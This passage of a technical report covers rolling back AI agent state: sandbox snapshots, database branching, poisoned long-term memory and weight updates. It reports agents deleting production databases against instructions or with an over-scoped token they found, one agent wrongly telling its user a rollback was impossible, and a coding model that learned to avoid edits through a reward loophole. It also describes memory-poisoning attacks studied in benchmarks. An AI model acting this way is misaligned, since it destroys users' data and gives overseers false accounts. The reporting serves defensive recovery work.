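Crab saves time by taking fewer snapshots, while *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes each snapshot faster. DeltaBox is designed mainly for agents that search by trying one course of action, returning to an earlier state, trying another and keeping the best result. The searches recorded in the paper had 30 rounds each, with an average of 26 snapshots and 28 restores, so even half a second per restore would add an average of 14 seconds to a search.

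DeltaBox saves only what has changed since the last snapshot, using copy-on-write for both files and running programs. On average, a step in these searches changed only 12.2% of the agent's memory (RAM) and about 0.005% of its file data.

The agent's files sit in a stack of layers, and only the top layer can be changed. A program that opens a file gets the version from the highest layer that has one. To take a snapshot, DeltaBox freezes the top layer and places an empty one above it. To go back, it switches to the stack recorded for that snapshot and adds a new empty layer on top. The switch takes about 0.19 ms, however far back the snapshot is. Linux already had layered folders, but it fixed the stack when it attached the folder, so switching required closing all open files and restarting the agent's programs. DeltaBox can switch while files are open. It numbers each switch, and when a program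 next uses a file it opened before the latest switch, the file system looks that file up again in the current stack.

DeltaBox captures running programs with *fork*, a standard operation that duplicates a process. The duplicate shares the original's memory, and the system copies a piece of memory only when one of the two changes it. At each snapshot, DeltaBox forks the agent's process and freezes the duplicate as a *template*. To restore the snapshot, it ends the current process and forks the template, which remains available for further restores.

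Templates take up memory. In a search without limits, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 snapshots. DeltaBox therefore also writes a CRIU copy of each template to disk in the background and can delete templates it hasn't used recently. Restoring from the disk copy takes 9.29 ms on average.

Fork copies only one of a process's threads (lines of execution that run in parallel). It can also leave network connections broken, so DeltaBox keeps the connection to the model in a separate program. If the agent still has other threads or programs running when DeltaBox takes the snapshot, it can't use a template and restores from the CRIU copy instead.

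The copies of the files and the process must also come from the same moment. DeltaBox takes a snapshot only when the agent has finished an action and is waiting for its next command, so both copies reflect the state after that action. It adds the snapshot to its index last, so a later restore can't mistakenly use a snapshot that failed partway through.

During a restore, DeltaBox puts the old files back before it lets the process resume. If the process resumed first, it could read a file from the abandoned attempt and keep the contents in memory after the files had changed back. The restored agent would then be working from a version of the file that isn't in its history. DeltaBox can still restore the files and the process at the same time, because the new process gets no commands until both are ready.

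Dong and colleagues compared DeltaBox with E2B, running E2B's open-source software on their own server. They replayed the snapshots and restores from recorded searches on SWE-bench tasks and measured the average time from request to completion.

| Operation | DeltaBox | E2B on the researchers' server |
|---|---|---|
| Take a snapshot | 10.83 ms | 1,072 ms |
| Restore a snapshot | 1.86 ms | 424.7 ms |

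DeltaBox's 10.83 ms of work doesn't delay the agent, because it happens while the model is preparing its next answer. E2B pauses the whole virtual machine, so the agent has to wait. Over complete searches, DeltaBox's snapshots and restores added 1 to 2% to the time for model calls and actions, while E2B's added 64 to 86%.

However, the two systems save different things. E2B saves an entire virtual machine, and it spends most of the restore time waiting for the agent's software in the resumed machine to respond. DeltaBox restores a process inside a machine that keeps running. It doesn't save that machine's kernel or any files outside the task's folder, so unlike E2B, it can't reverse an agent's change to a system setting there. DeltaBox is therefore faster partly because it saves and restores less.

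DeltaBox can also skip snapshots after actions that only read data, which made up 77% of the snapshots in one of its tests. This is close to Crab's result, but DeltaBox uses a different method: it checks the text of the command and skips the snapshot only if every part of the command is on a list of harmless commands. The two systems could be combined, using Crab's inspection to determine when to save and DeltaBox to save the state.

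### The terminal session

Besides files and memory, a snapshot must capture the terminal session's current folder, temporary settings and background jobs, because later commands depend on them. If an agent is working in `invoices/2026` and a restore puts it back in the main folder, a command such as `rm *.tmp` deletes files from the main folder instead.

DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, found that a snapshot has to preserve the terminal device as well as the shell (the program that reads commands), because the shell depends on that device. DAPLab's system Waypoint saves files, programs and the terminal session together. The group also released StateFork, a common set of commands for taking and restoring snapshots. An agent that uses StateFork can run on Waypoint, on containers such as Docker, or on virtual machines without changes to its code.

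This let DAPLab run the same search method on several systems, using Terminal-Bench tasks. For comparison, it ran the agent 20 times from the beginning and kept the best attempt, which solved under 30% of the tasks after more than two hours. Searching with Docker, which saves only files, gave about the same result. A version of the container system Podman that saves files and memory but not the terminal session did worse. Waypoint matched the result of the 20 attempts in under 10 minutes and then surpassed it.

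DAPLab attributes Podman's poor result to slower snapshots and to missing terminal state, which confused the agent. The comparison does not separate the two causes, and DAPLab developed the winning system. But the result is consistent with the Crab experiment, in which a live agent also struggled in an environment that was almost right.

### Tying a database to the same snapshot

A small database that runs inside the sandbox needs no separate method, because a snapshot of files and programs includes it. Copying only its disk also works, but the copy is crash-consistent, so the database has to recover from its log before it can be used. In a post about copying Postgres databases, fn2 reports that recovery can take 30 seconds, while a copy of a database that was shut down properly may be ready in 300 ms.

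Most important databases run on their own servers, often at another company, so the operator needs a record of which database state matches each state of the agent.

Neon, a company that hosts Postgres databases, describes one solution in a guide from November 2026. Its storage uses copy-on-write, so it can take a snapshot without copying the data. It can also create a *branch*, a separate copy of the database that shares all unchanged data with the original and has its own address. The guide uses a demonstration agent that manages a table of users and receives an instruction to add a user and then delete the whole table:

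1. The agent adds the user. Deleting the table requires approval, so the agent's software pauses before that step.
2. A script takes a database snapshot and saves the agent's state, including the conversation and the pending tool call. It writes the snapshot's ID and the agent's state into the same file.
3. The script approves the deletion, and the agent deletes the table.
4. To go back, a second script restores the database from the snapshot. Only then does it load the agent's state.
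5. The script rejects the pending deletion and gives a reason. The agent continues from there and leaves the table alone.

The agent can't change anything between the two copies, because it is waiting for approval. As in DeltaBox, the data is back in place before the agent resumes. Neon puts the restored data on a new branch, gives that branch the old address and keeps the previous branch under another name. The application needs no new settings, and the operator can still look at the data from before the rollback.

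Replit, the app-building service, used a similar design with timestamps instead of snapshot IDs. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) reports that Neon kept the full history of each app's database, typically for up to seven days. When a user wanted to preview an old checkpoint, Replit loaded the code and the agent's memory from that point and asked Neon for a branch of the database at the exact time of the checkpoint. If the user then decided to roll back, the branch replaced the current database. A timestamp is less precise than a snapshot ID because the two companies' clocks may differ slightly, but this does no harm if nothing is writing to the database around the time of the checkpoint.

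According to Replit's newer documentation, a rollback returns the files, the development database and the agent's memory to the checkpoint together. Earlier documentation described restoring the development database as optional. The production database is still restored separately, and its owner can return it to any second within a set period, which is seven days by default and up to 28 days on the more expensive plans.

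To return a live app and its data to the same moment, the owner has to restore the production database, roll the code back to the matching checkpoint and publish the app again. Customers may use the app between these steps, while the new code is running on the old data. To avoid this, the owner would have to take the app offline for a few minutes.

### Databases that other people are using

You can take a snapshot of a busy database while other users keep working. The snapshot contains every transaction that finished before it and none that finished later. Restoring it is harder, because that also removes everything the other users have written since.

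Suppose the bookkeeping company keeps its ledger in a shared database, and three employees have entered 40 invoices since Monday at 09:00. Restoring the 09:00 snapshot on Tuesday would remove both the agent's mistakes and the 40 invoices. The employees may still remember entering the invoices, and letters to customers may already include the invoice numbers.

Neon's guide describes a similar case, in which an agent sorts a batch of financial transactions into the wrong categories and the company notices ten days later. Restoring the live database would erase ten days of user activity, so the guide recommends creating a branch from the ten-day-old snapshot and loading the agent's state from the same day. The agent then repeats the work on the branch with corrected instructions, without affecting the live database. Finally, a script copies the corrected transactions into the live database.

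That last step is the hard part, and the company has to write the script itself. An employee may have corrected some of the categories by hand in the meantime, and the script shouldn't overwrite these corrections with the agent's new results. Other records, such as a tax estimate, may depend on the wrong categories. The branch shows only what the agent should have written, so the company can't use it to find these records. It can find them only if its database tracks which entries each record was created from.

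A company can reduce the problem by giving the agent its own branch from the start and moving its changes into the live database only after a check. A rollback before the check affects nobody else. But the agent doesn't see other users' latest entries while it works on the branch, so this suits a monthly reconciliation better than, say, taking bookings.

### Where to keep the snapshots

Fast snapshots are usually stored close to the agent. DeltaBox keeps its templates in the memory of the virtual machine the agent works in, and its CRIU copies and file layers on that machine's disk. This is fine for an hour-long search, but an operator who loses the machine also loses the snapshots.

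Crab can also keep its snapshots on storage shared by several machines. Wu, Chang and colleagues tested this for cheap cloud computers that the provider can take back at short notice. Saving a sandbox and restoring it on another machine took a median of 0.71 seconds. However, a second machine doesn't help if the agent can delete the shared storage.

It can be difficult to find out what data is recoverable. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with Replit's agent. He reported that the agent had deleted the app's production database despite instructions not to change anything. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and it restored the data. A model has no direct view of a hosting company's backups, so its answer about them may be a guess. An operator should check with the platform before giving up on the data, and before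 doing anything that could overwrite it.

The other incident happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports the account of its founder, Jeremy Crane. A Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in a test environment when its login details didn't work. It tried to fix this by deleting a *volume*, a unit of disk storage at the hosting company Railway. The volume contained the production database, and according to Crane the deletion took about nine seconds. The agent had found an access token that PocketOS created for managing web domains but that also allowed it to delete volumes.

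Reports differ on what PocketOS lost because the facts changed within days. In the first post, on April 25, Crane wrote that the call had also deleted all the volume's backups and that the latest usable copy was three months old. The next day, Crane wrote that Railway's CEO, Jake Cooper, had stepped in and that the company had restored the data within 30 minutes. Cooper confirmed this to ABC News, and Tom's Hardware described the data as apparently restored in full. The 30 minutes are counted from when Cooper and Crane were in contact. Crane's first post describes 30 hours of disruption, with customers unable to rely on their bookings. Articles that report a permanent loss or three months of lost data follow the first post.

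Crane and Railway also disagree about the backups. Abdelwahab, a Railway engineer, writes in the company's account that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the control panel. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" for every customer at another site, in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data center. PocketOS could not see or restore these copies itself, so for the first day its recovery depended on reaching the right person at Railway.

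Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo deletions they made in the control panel, but the older programming interface that the agent used had no such delay. Railway has since added one, and it now delays the deletion of backups as well. The delay protects against any agent that acts quickly, whatever its reasons. Giving the agent a token that can't delete storage or backups would add further protection.

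Railway's safeguard covers only some kinds of deletion. Soon after the incident, another customer, docrocket-mad, reported in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that a database command had deleted the tables of a production database with bookings and financial records, and asked for the same help. The accepted reply on Railway's support forum was that the volume was intact, and that the company can reverse the deletion of a volume but not a command that a customer runs inside the database. To recover from such a command, the customer needs a backup made before it ran.

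Railway's *Backups* describes how customers can schedule backups. Railway keeps daily backups for six days and weekly ones for 27 days, but this customer's control panel showed none. The customer had copied the database's files before restarting anything, and was trying to reconstruct the tables from the database's log.

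## What does it take to roll back an agent's long-term memory?

An agent's long-term memory is usually stored in a database or a folder of text files, and an operator can copy and restore it like other data. But the agent also writes new records based on old ones. It condenses ten conversations into a summary, merges two notes about the same customer, or draws a general lesson from a task that went wrong. If an original record is false, any record derived from it may be false too.

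Condensing a record can also make it more harmful. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who hides a payment instruction in a supplier's document. The instruction is valid only until June 30, but the agent stores it without the date and sends a payment to an obsolete account on July 13.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists the places where a single record can leave traces: conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, lessons, stores shared with other agents, and audit records. Deleting the original record does not remove any of these traces.

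*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) used made-up secret codes to test whether deleted information can be recovered from an agent's memory. An agent received a code, built a summary of its memory, and then lost the original record. A matched agent went through the same steps without ever seeing the code, which ruled out lucky guesses. One direct question recovered the deleted code in 68% of 200 cases, and in none for the matched agent. This is unsurprising, because the summary copied the records word for word. In a more informative test, the memory held only the code's three components, in separate records, and a public rule for joining them. A search of the memory for the full code would have found nothing, but three small models still rebuilt it exactly in 62% to 99% of cases.

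### Restoring the whole store

The simplest remedy is to roll the entire store back to a version from before the false record. This removes everything in the store that the agent later based on the false record, including records nobody has connected with the error. It also removes every good record written since then.

Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoMem*, built such a system for agents that run on Google's Agent Development Kit. Each time the agent writes to memory, ChronoMem does four things in a single database transaction:

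1. It adds the change to a permanent log.
2. It saves a snapshot of the whole memory as a new version.
3. It stores a short description of the version, with the facts that changed, a plain-language summary, the type of change and the time.
4. It moves a pointer to the new version. The agent reads only from the version the pointer marks.

A rollback loads an old snapshot, moves the pointer back and deletes the later versions. Google's hosted memory service also keeps old revisions, but separately for each record. An operator who wants to restore the whole memory as it stood on Monday would have to find the right revision of every record.

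The operator can name a version by its ID, or a user can describe it, for example as the memory "before the Paris trip". ChronoMem then searches the version descriptions twice, once for matching words and once for similar meaning. It combines the two rankings with the formula

score = 1 / (60 + rank by words) + 1 / (60 + rank by meaning).

A version that ranks first by words and third by meaning scores 1/61 + 1/63, or about 0.032. One that ranks first by words but fortieth by meaning scores about 0.026, so ranking high in both searches counts for more than ranking first in only one. Finally, another model compares the request with each of the best candidates and picks one.

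Su and colleagues tested this on two benchmarks. LoCoMo consists of very long conversations spread over many sessions, and MemoryAgentBench gives an agent information that keeps changing. The agent first took in the whole history, then had to go back to an earlier state on request and answer questions or write a summary as if nothing later had happened. The requests contained no dates, session numbers or version IDs.

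ChronoMem picked the exact version in 20.5% of cases on LoCoMo and 33.4% on MemoryAgentBench, according to the paper's results tables, though its text gives 39.4% for MemoryAgentBench. Combining the two searches without the final model picked the exact version in 12.0% and 24.3% of cases. ChronoMem had the right version among its top five candidates in 38.9% and 60.2% of cases, and its choice was within two versions of the target in 31.2% and 58.0%.

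The answers after the rollback were better than those from three alternatives that left the memory unchanged. One only told the model to answer as of the earlier time, another gave it the same instruction along with the full history, and the third searched the memory for relevant passages. Each cell gives the scores in percent for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

| Method | LoCoMo questions | MemoryAgentBench questions | LoCoMo summaries | MemoryAgentBench summaries |
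|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 2.3 / 2.8 / 0.9 | 0.8 / 1.2 / 0.0 | 10 / 9 / 4 | 2 / 3 / 0 |
| Instruction and full history | 19.3 / 20.6 / 13.5 | 21.3 / 24.7 / 14.9 | 17 / 13 / 11 | 8 / 8 / 1 |
| Search only | 28.9 / 27.1 / 19.4 | 35.5 / 34.2 / 31.0 | 21 / 20 / 14 | 3 / 2 / 0 |
| ChronoMem | 36.1 / 38.5 / 31.3 | 53.8 / 55.1 / 44.6 | 25 / 22 / 17 | 13 / 14 / 7 |

Telling a model to ignore what it has since learned is a poor substitute for a rollback, at least with models this small. But ChronoMem restored the wrong version more often than its answer scores suggest, because a neighboring version often contains the same fact. For an operator, this is a serious error, since going back too far deletes the version the user wanted. It would be safer to show the user a few candidates before restoring anything, or to use the version ID, which avoids the search. The bookkeeping company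 knows when the fraudulent email arrived, so it can ask for version 412.

ChronoMem rolls back only the agent's memory. It keeps a single line of versions, with no way to explore an old version beside the current one and merge the two later. Su and colleagues did not test it with many users writing at once, which could be slow because its database accepts only one writer at a time.

### Removing one record and everything built on it

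Suppose the bookkeeping company had discovered the fraud on Friday instead of Tuesday. By Friday, the agent would have written to memory 19 times since version 412, bringing it to version 431, and three of those writes would be affected.

| Version | What the agent wrote | What it was based on | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 413 | The false bank account, in place of the correct one | The fraudulent email | Put back the account from version 412 |
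| 417 | A summary of payment details for three suppliers | The false account and two older records | Write the summary again from the corrected records |
| 421 | A lesson that this supplier's invoices often show a wrong account number | The summary and a genuine invoice | Delete |
| The other 16 | Customers' tax numbers, due dates and so on | Other sources | Keep |

Restoring version 412 would remove all three errors, along with 16 good records. A selective rollback would keep the good records, but the company would have to find the errors. A search for the false account number would find the record and the summary but miss the lesson, which doesn't contain the number. If the lesson stayed in memory, it would make the agent distrust every genuine invoice from this supplier.

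Deleting the false record is not enough either, because the agent overwrote the correct account when it stored the false one. The company has to restore the old value from version 412, so even a selective rollback needs a version history. The repaired memory becomes version 432, a state the agent has never been in.

To find the lesson, the company needs each record to link back to the sources it came from and forward to the records and decisions that used it. Ding and colleagues propose storing these links with every record, along with who authorized it, whom it may be used for, and whether it is a fact, a preference or a rule. The agent's software has to record the link to a decision when the agent acts, because that link may be impossible to reconstruct later. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, likewise concludes that recovery requires a graph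 connecting evidence, tools, memory and actions.

Saleh and colleagues tested such links by removing every summary whose recorded sources included the deleted code and rebuilding it from the remaining records. After that, no question recovered a code. However, their benchmark recorded every link, which real memory stores rarely do. Some stores don't even allow the deletion. In *memorywire*, a proposal for a common agent memory format, Munirathinam (2026) reports that the memory framework Cognee does not give outside programs the IDs they need to delete single records.

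Deciding what counts as a source is also hard. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, show that without a way to trace influence word by word, an operator can certify as clean only what the agent produced in a session before it read the false information. By this standard, the bookkeeping company should also distrust whatever else the agent stored after reading the email in Monday's session, and everything from later sessions in which it retrieved the false account or the summary. If the agent consults the false record daily, little of its later memory will remain. The company could instead rely only on the sources the agent names when it writes a record, which would save more of the memory but miss any influence the agent didn't mention.

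Links don't show whether a record is still true, either. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a memory system for groups of agents, gives the example of a genuine booking confirmation that can still be traced to its source after someone cancels the booking.

The forward links also lead to things outside the memory. Ding and colleagues distinguish rollback of internal state, workflows and external effects. Internal state includes stored facts and summaries, such as the false account in the bookkeeping example. A workflow is a partly done task, such as the half-prepared batch of payments, and the 4,000 euros are an external effect. The 27 works on rollback in their survey cover all three kinds, and they expect rollback of external effects to be the rarest. None of the 435 works they reviewed reported how often recovery from corrupted state succeeded or what resources it required.

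### Experiments on cleaning poisoned memory

Several studies from 2026 provide such numbers. In the largest, Chen, Xie and colleagues ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent framework, memory system and model. In each case, the agent met malicious content during an ordinary task, and it stored that content 84.2% of the time. The researchers then made two copies of the poisoned memory. They used one to test whether the attack worked in a later task. With the other, they asked the agent to clean up its memory, always using the same neutral request, which did not identify the bad record.

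On average, the agents removed or neutralized the malicious content in 86.3% of the poisoned cases. But they kept all the good records they should have kept in only 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. An operator who checks only that the bad record is gone would therefore overestimate how often the repairs succeeded.

The averages hide large differences. When both used GPT-5.5 and the memory system A-MEM, the agent framework OpenClaw repaired 93% of cases and Hermes repaired 24%. Chen, Xie and colleagues ran each case only once per combination and used a model judge that agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time, but neither limitation is likely to explain a gap of 69 percentage points. Operators should test the exact combination they use, because neither the model nor the memory system alone predicts how well a repair will work.

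Munirathinam compared seven automatic recovery procedures on a memory store with 30 poisoned entries. The score combines how much poison a procedure removes, how much useful memory it keeps, and whether the poison comes back. Doing nothing and deleting everything both score zero. The best procedure deleted every entry from an untrusted source and scored 0.64 out of 1. A set of detectors that examined each entry's content scored 0.036. The low score makes sense because the detectors look for signs of an attack, such as suspicious commands or leaked passwords, and a false bank account looks like a real one.

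No automatic procedure that preserved the rest of the memory could remove poison from inside an otherwise legitimate record. If the bookkeeping agent had stored the false account in the same note as the supplier's real delivery address, deleting the note would have deleted the address too. Munirathinam's tool sets such records aside for a person to review. The test is small, and Munirathinam designed both the benchmark and the memory format that did best on it, so the size of that format's advantage is uncertain.

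Results are much better when the operator already knows which record is bad. In *MemPoison* (2026), researchers deleted the poisoned entry they had planted and let the agent search its memory again. More than 90% of the poisoned answers became clean. The difference from the 56.1% in MemSecBench suggests that finding the bad records, and leaving the others alone, is harder than deleting them.

### Copies outside the memory store

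Correctly repairing the store may not change what the agent does, because the agent has already read the record. Yao and colleagues tested this in 280 short sessions. In each one, the agent took in a piece of information and used it in an answer, and sometimes also in a summary or a plan. The researchers then tried different ways of making the agent forget the information.

Deleting the record from memory had no effect on the current session, where the information still appeared in 86% to 100% of cases, as often as with no deletion. When the researchers instead told the agent to forget the information and then asked about it in six different ways, including "what were you told to forget?", at least one question brought it out in every session tested. The instruction had looked more successful than deletion before they asked these questions.

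The information can also influence an agent that never mentions it. In another test, the agent had to choose between two similar providers after the user had withdrawn an objection to one of them. An agent that had never known of the objection avoided that provider 32% of the time. After the memory record was deleted, or the agent was told to forget, it avoided the provider every time and never gave the objection as a reason.

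The successful method returns the session to the point just before the information arrived and repeats the later steps without it. If the information arrived at step τ of T, this means repeating T − τ + 1 steps, so information that arrived at step 18 of 20 requires repeating three. The results matched those of a complete restart but required recomputing only about one ninth as many tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes). The method assumes that the repeated steps have no effects outside the system and that the user would have written the same messages anyway.

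A rollback also has to return the KV cache to the same point as the conversation. When Yao and colleagues removed only the unwanted text's entries from the cache, the information still came out in up to 93% of cases, because the model had computed the later entries with that text in its context.

Other copies are easier to overlook:

- **Search indexes.** Many memory stores keep a separate index for searching by meaning. ChronoMem updates its index only after it has restored the memory and doesn't guarantee that the update succeeds, so a search might still return a record that no longer exists in the store.
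- **Other parts of the same memory.** *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, traced a malicious instruction in the memory framework Letta. A single write in the first session put it in two places, an archive and a block of text that Letta always shows the model, and the block was still in use before session 20. In another framework, Memora, a search did not return the poisoned record itself but returned a harmless fact linked to it, and the link brought the poison into the context.
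- **Project files.** If the bookkeeping company repairs only the memory, the agent may read the false account in the payment file the next day and store it again.
- **Other agents.** A purchasing agent may have copied the supplier's details into its own memory. The system in *TRACE* keeps each agent's private memories in that agent's own store, so that information the group has rejected can't return through another agent's memory.

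An agent can also restore a deleted record from its current conversation. When Saleh and colleagues let the model Qwen2.5-7B save a code it had just recovered, the number of later sessions that produced the code rose from 64 of 76 to all 76. Two other models showed no consistent change. An operator should therefore end or rewind all sessions that have read the bad record before repairing the store. Even then, anything nightly training has already put into the adapter remains.

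### Testing an update before the agent uses it

Since repairs are this difficult, it would help to reject bad updates before the agent builds on them. *The Past Is Prologue* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes Janus, a program that sometimes tests a new version of the memory against the previous one and keeps the better one. Janus is designed for agents that solve a series of tasks and revise their notes after each one.

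Testing every update would take a lot of computation, so Janus first checks whether an update is unusual. It represents each version of the memory as a vector (a list of numbers that reflects its meaning) and compares the direction of the latest change with a running average of earlier changes. If the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, Janus tests the update. Otherwise, it accepts the update without testing it.

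The test uses up to 25 earlier tasks. Twelve represent the whole range of tasks so far, eight are tasks where the choice of memory has previously made the difference between a right and a wrong answer, and five are recent. The model solves them with the old memory and again with the new one. The paper gives four examples:

| Change in the new memory | Score with old memory | Score with new memory | Decision |
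|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces advice on robotics tasks with rules for sorting news articles | 58.3% | 25.0% | Keep old |
| Adds a method for classifying images | 53.3% | 86.7% | Accept new |
| Adds the rule that the product of three consecutive integers is divisible by 6 | 73.3% | 53.3% | Keep old |
| Replaces a simple percentage rule with a method for converting repeating decimals | 42.9% | 57.1% | Accept new |

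The rule about consecutive integers is correct, but Janus rejected it because the model did worse on the test tasks with it. One extra true sentence seems unlikely to do so much harm, so chance may have played a part. Each test had at most 25 tasks, so the last decision in the table depended on at most three answers.

Janus still seems to help over many updates. Chen, Dong and colleagues tested it with two ways of writing memory and two models on six benchmarks. It improved the result in every case, by an average of 2.7 to 4.6 percentage points depending on the combination. The gains are sensitive to the settings, though. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy rose from 73.4% to 81.5% with the standard settings, but only to between 74.9% and 78.5% when the researchers changed the number of stored test tasks.

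Janus would probably have accepted the false bank account. A wrong account number doesn't make an agent worse at its other tasks, so the score would drop only if the test included a payment to that supplier and the correct account number to check against. The bookkeeping company could add such a test for each important supplier, using account numbers it has confirmed by telephone and stored where the agent can't change them. Janus also compares only the newest version with the previous one, so once it had accepted the false account, it would not check for it again.

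## What changes when the weights are updated during deployment?

Repairing an agent's memory doesn't change what training has already put into its weights. For most agents this doesn't matter, because nobody trains the weights after deployment. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined 20 deployed systems, and 14 of them ran on off-the-shelf models without further training. Five used models fine-tuned on examples, some only for certain customers. One used a model trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

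If the weights are fixed, restoring the model means selecting an earlier version by name, which works only while the provider still serves it. OpenAI classes its models as active, deprecated (still working, but with a shutdown date) or shut down. *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gives December 11, 2026 as the shutdown date for the August 2025 version of GPT-5. After that date, snapshots of agents built on that version will lack their model, like those built on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

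Cursor's coding model Composer changes much faster, with a new version as often as every five hours. Each version is trained on billions of tokens from users' sessions with the previous version (Jackson et al., 2026). A snapshot that records only the name "Composer" may not identify the weights, because several versions can carry that name on the same day.

Frequent updates also make it harder to tell when a problem began. Composer once learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because training did not penalize it for code it hadn't written. It made fewer and fewer edits until Cursor noticed and corrected the reward. A change like this can build up over many versions, each only slightly worse than the last, so there may be no single bad update to undo.

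An agent can also learn a lot without any change to its weights. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model on series of related tasks, such as 22 problems from one code repository. The model solved 28.8% of the tasks when it kept nothing from one task to the next, 49.4% with its earlier attempts in the context, and 51.6% with an adapter also trained on those attempts. In this test, most of the benefit came from text, which is far easier to roll back than weights. But with old attempts in its context, the agent often skipped checks on the current task, and training the adapter brought some of those checks back.

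If an operator trains the weights during deployment, restoring an earlier version can leave it mismatched with the KV cache, the agent's memory, or text the newer version has already written.

### Weights and the KV cache

When an operator switches adapters during a conversation, the KV cache no longer matches the weights. The simple solution is to discard the cache and recompute it from the whole text. This takes longer as the conversation grows, and the operator has to repeat it for each open conversation.

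Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LiveLoRA*, describe a faster method and define what it has to achieve. For a text *x* and adapter version *v*, the correct state has three parts:

*S*ᵥ(*x*) = (*φ*ᵥ, *C*ᵥ(*x*), *ℓ*ᵥ(*x*))

*φ*ᵥ is the adapter at version *v*, *C*ᵥ(*x*) is the cache that version *v* would compute by reading the whole text, and *ℓ*ᵥ(*x*) are the resulting scores for every possible next token. A running model is *version-coherent* if its adapter, cache and scores all belong to the same version. For example, a system that loads adapter 7 but keeps the cache from adapter 8 is not version-coherent.

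LiveLoRA avoids the rereading by limiting what an adapter can change. A language model is a stack of blocks, and each block passes its results to the next. LiveLoRA puts the adapter only in the last block, so the input *u* that this block receives for a given token is the same in every version. The cache stores a key and a value for each token, and in the last block the key is

*k* = *R*(*Wu* + *b* + *sBAu*)

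*W* and *b* are the model's original weights, *s* is a fixed scale, *R* encodes the token's position, and *A* and *B* are the adapter's two small matrices. For keys and values, LiveLoRA also keeps *A* fixed, so only *B* differs between versions. It saves *Wu* + *b* and *Au* when it first reads a token. To switch versions, it combines these saved numbers with the new *B*, which takes far less computation than running the text through the whole model. Values are computed the same way, but without *R*.

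The switch must also not leave a conversation with parts from two versions:

1. Training works on a separate copy of the adapter.
2. When a new version is ready, LiveLoRA notes the state of every open conversation. It then computes the new cache entries and next-token scores privately, without changing the version in use.
3. It locks the system and checks that the adapter, the set of conversations and their texts are still the same. If a conversation has grown in the meantime, it rejects the prepared update.
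4. Otherwise it commits the update, replacing the adapter, caches and scores together.

If an error occurs before the commit, the old version stays in place. Huang and colleagues measured the switch with a model of 3 billion weights:

| Open conversations | LiveLoRA | Rereading the full text |
|---|---|---|
| One, with 2,048 tokens | 17 ms | 41 ms |
| One, with 32,700 tokens | 18 ms | 919 ms |
| 32, with 8,192 tokens each | 66 ms | 4,534 ms |

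The formula works for any version of *B*, so LiveLoRA should be able to return to an earlier adapter as quickly as it moves to a new one.

The restriction to the last block is a serious limit because LoRA adapters usually change many blocks. Changing an earlier block changes the inputs to all later blocks, so the system has to recompute those blocks for the whole text. Huang and colleagues used random updates and did not test how much an agent can learn with an adapter in the last block alone. The commit also protects only a running process. LiveLoRA cannot recover after a crash, so an operator still needs every adapter version on disk.

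Saving the extra numbers makes each new token slightly slower to produce. For a conversation of 8,000 tokens, LiveLoRA saves time overall only if the adapter changes at least once every 600 tokens or so. Rereading the text once is faster if the adapter is updated nightly.

Keeping the old cache would take even less compute, but the evidence is mixed on how much harm this does. In the LiveLoRA tests, an outdated cache changed the model's most likely next token in 8.0% to 17.3% of cases, and in 35.4% after a long series of updates.

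Some training systems deliberately keep caches computed with old weights. During reinforcement learning, a model may still be writing long answers when new weights arrive, and recomputing every cache takes time. *PipelineRL* (2025) updates the weights in the middle of an answer and keeps the cache. In a test with answers of up to 2,048 tokens and as many as 32 updates per answer, keeping the cache moved the outputs only slightly further from those of the newest weights than recomputing it did. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses the same method and reports up to four times the throughput with no loss of accuracy.

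Agent sessions run much longer than that. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent in sessions of up to 100 turns and rebuilt all caches after every update. They measured the effect of a cache that was ten updates old using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was 0.0007, or 5.7 times what rounding differences alone produced. In the LiveLoRA tests it was between 0.027 and 0.038, about 40 to 50 times larger. The models and texts differ, but the size of the updates probably explains much of the gap. Liu and colleagues compared weights ten small training steps apart, while the random updates in the LiveLoRA tests were apparently much larger.

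An old cache thus does little harm after a few small training steps, but a rollback may undo a whole night of training or more. A training system can also compensate for the mismatch. *Motif 3* (2026) keeps old caches but adjusts each token's influence on training according to how its probability has changed under the new weights. No such correction is available once a deployed agent has sent a payment based on a wrong token. Operators should therefore discard the cache when they restore older weights, since rereading a long conversation takes only about a second on a small model.

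### Weights and memory

An agent's memory affects its weights through training data, because the records it retrieves become part of the transcripts used in later training runs.

*MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns through both memory and weights. When the agent fails at tasks, another model studies the failures and writes short instructions, called skills, such as backing up a file before changing it. The agent can use these skills immediately. Reinforcement learning updates the weights of an adapter less often, while the user is asleep, in a meeting or away from the keyboard.

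Suppose the agent fails a task with version 4 of its skill library, and the failure leads to a new skill in version 5. Training on the failed session would then penalize the model for a mistake that the new skill already prevents. MetaClaw therefore stamps each session with the version of the skill library it used. When the library advances from version *g* to *g* + 1, MetaClaw discards all waiting sessions stamped *g* or lower. The paper is not fully consistent, because it also describes training on sessions from several library versions, which this rule would prevent.

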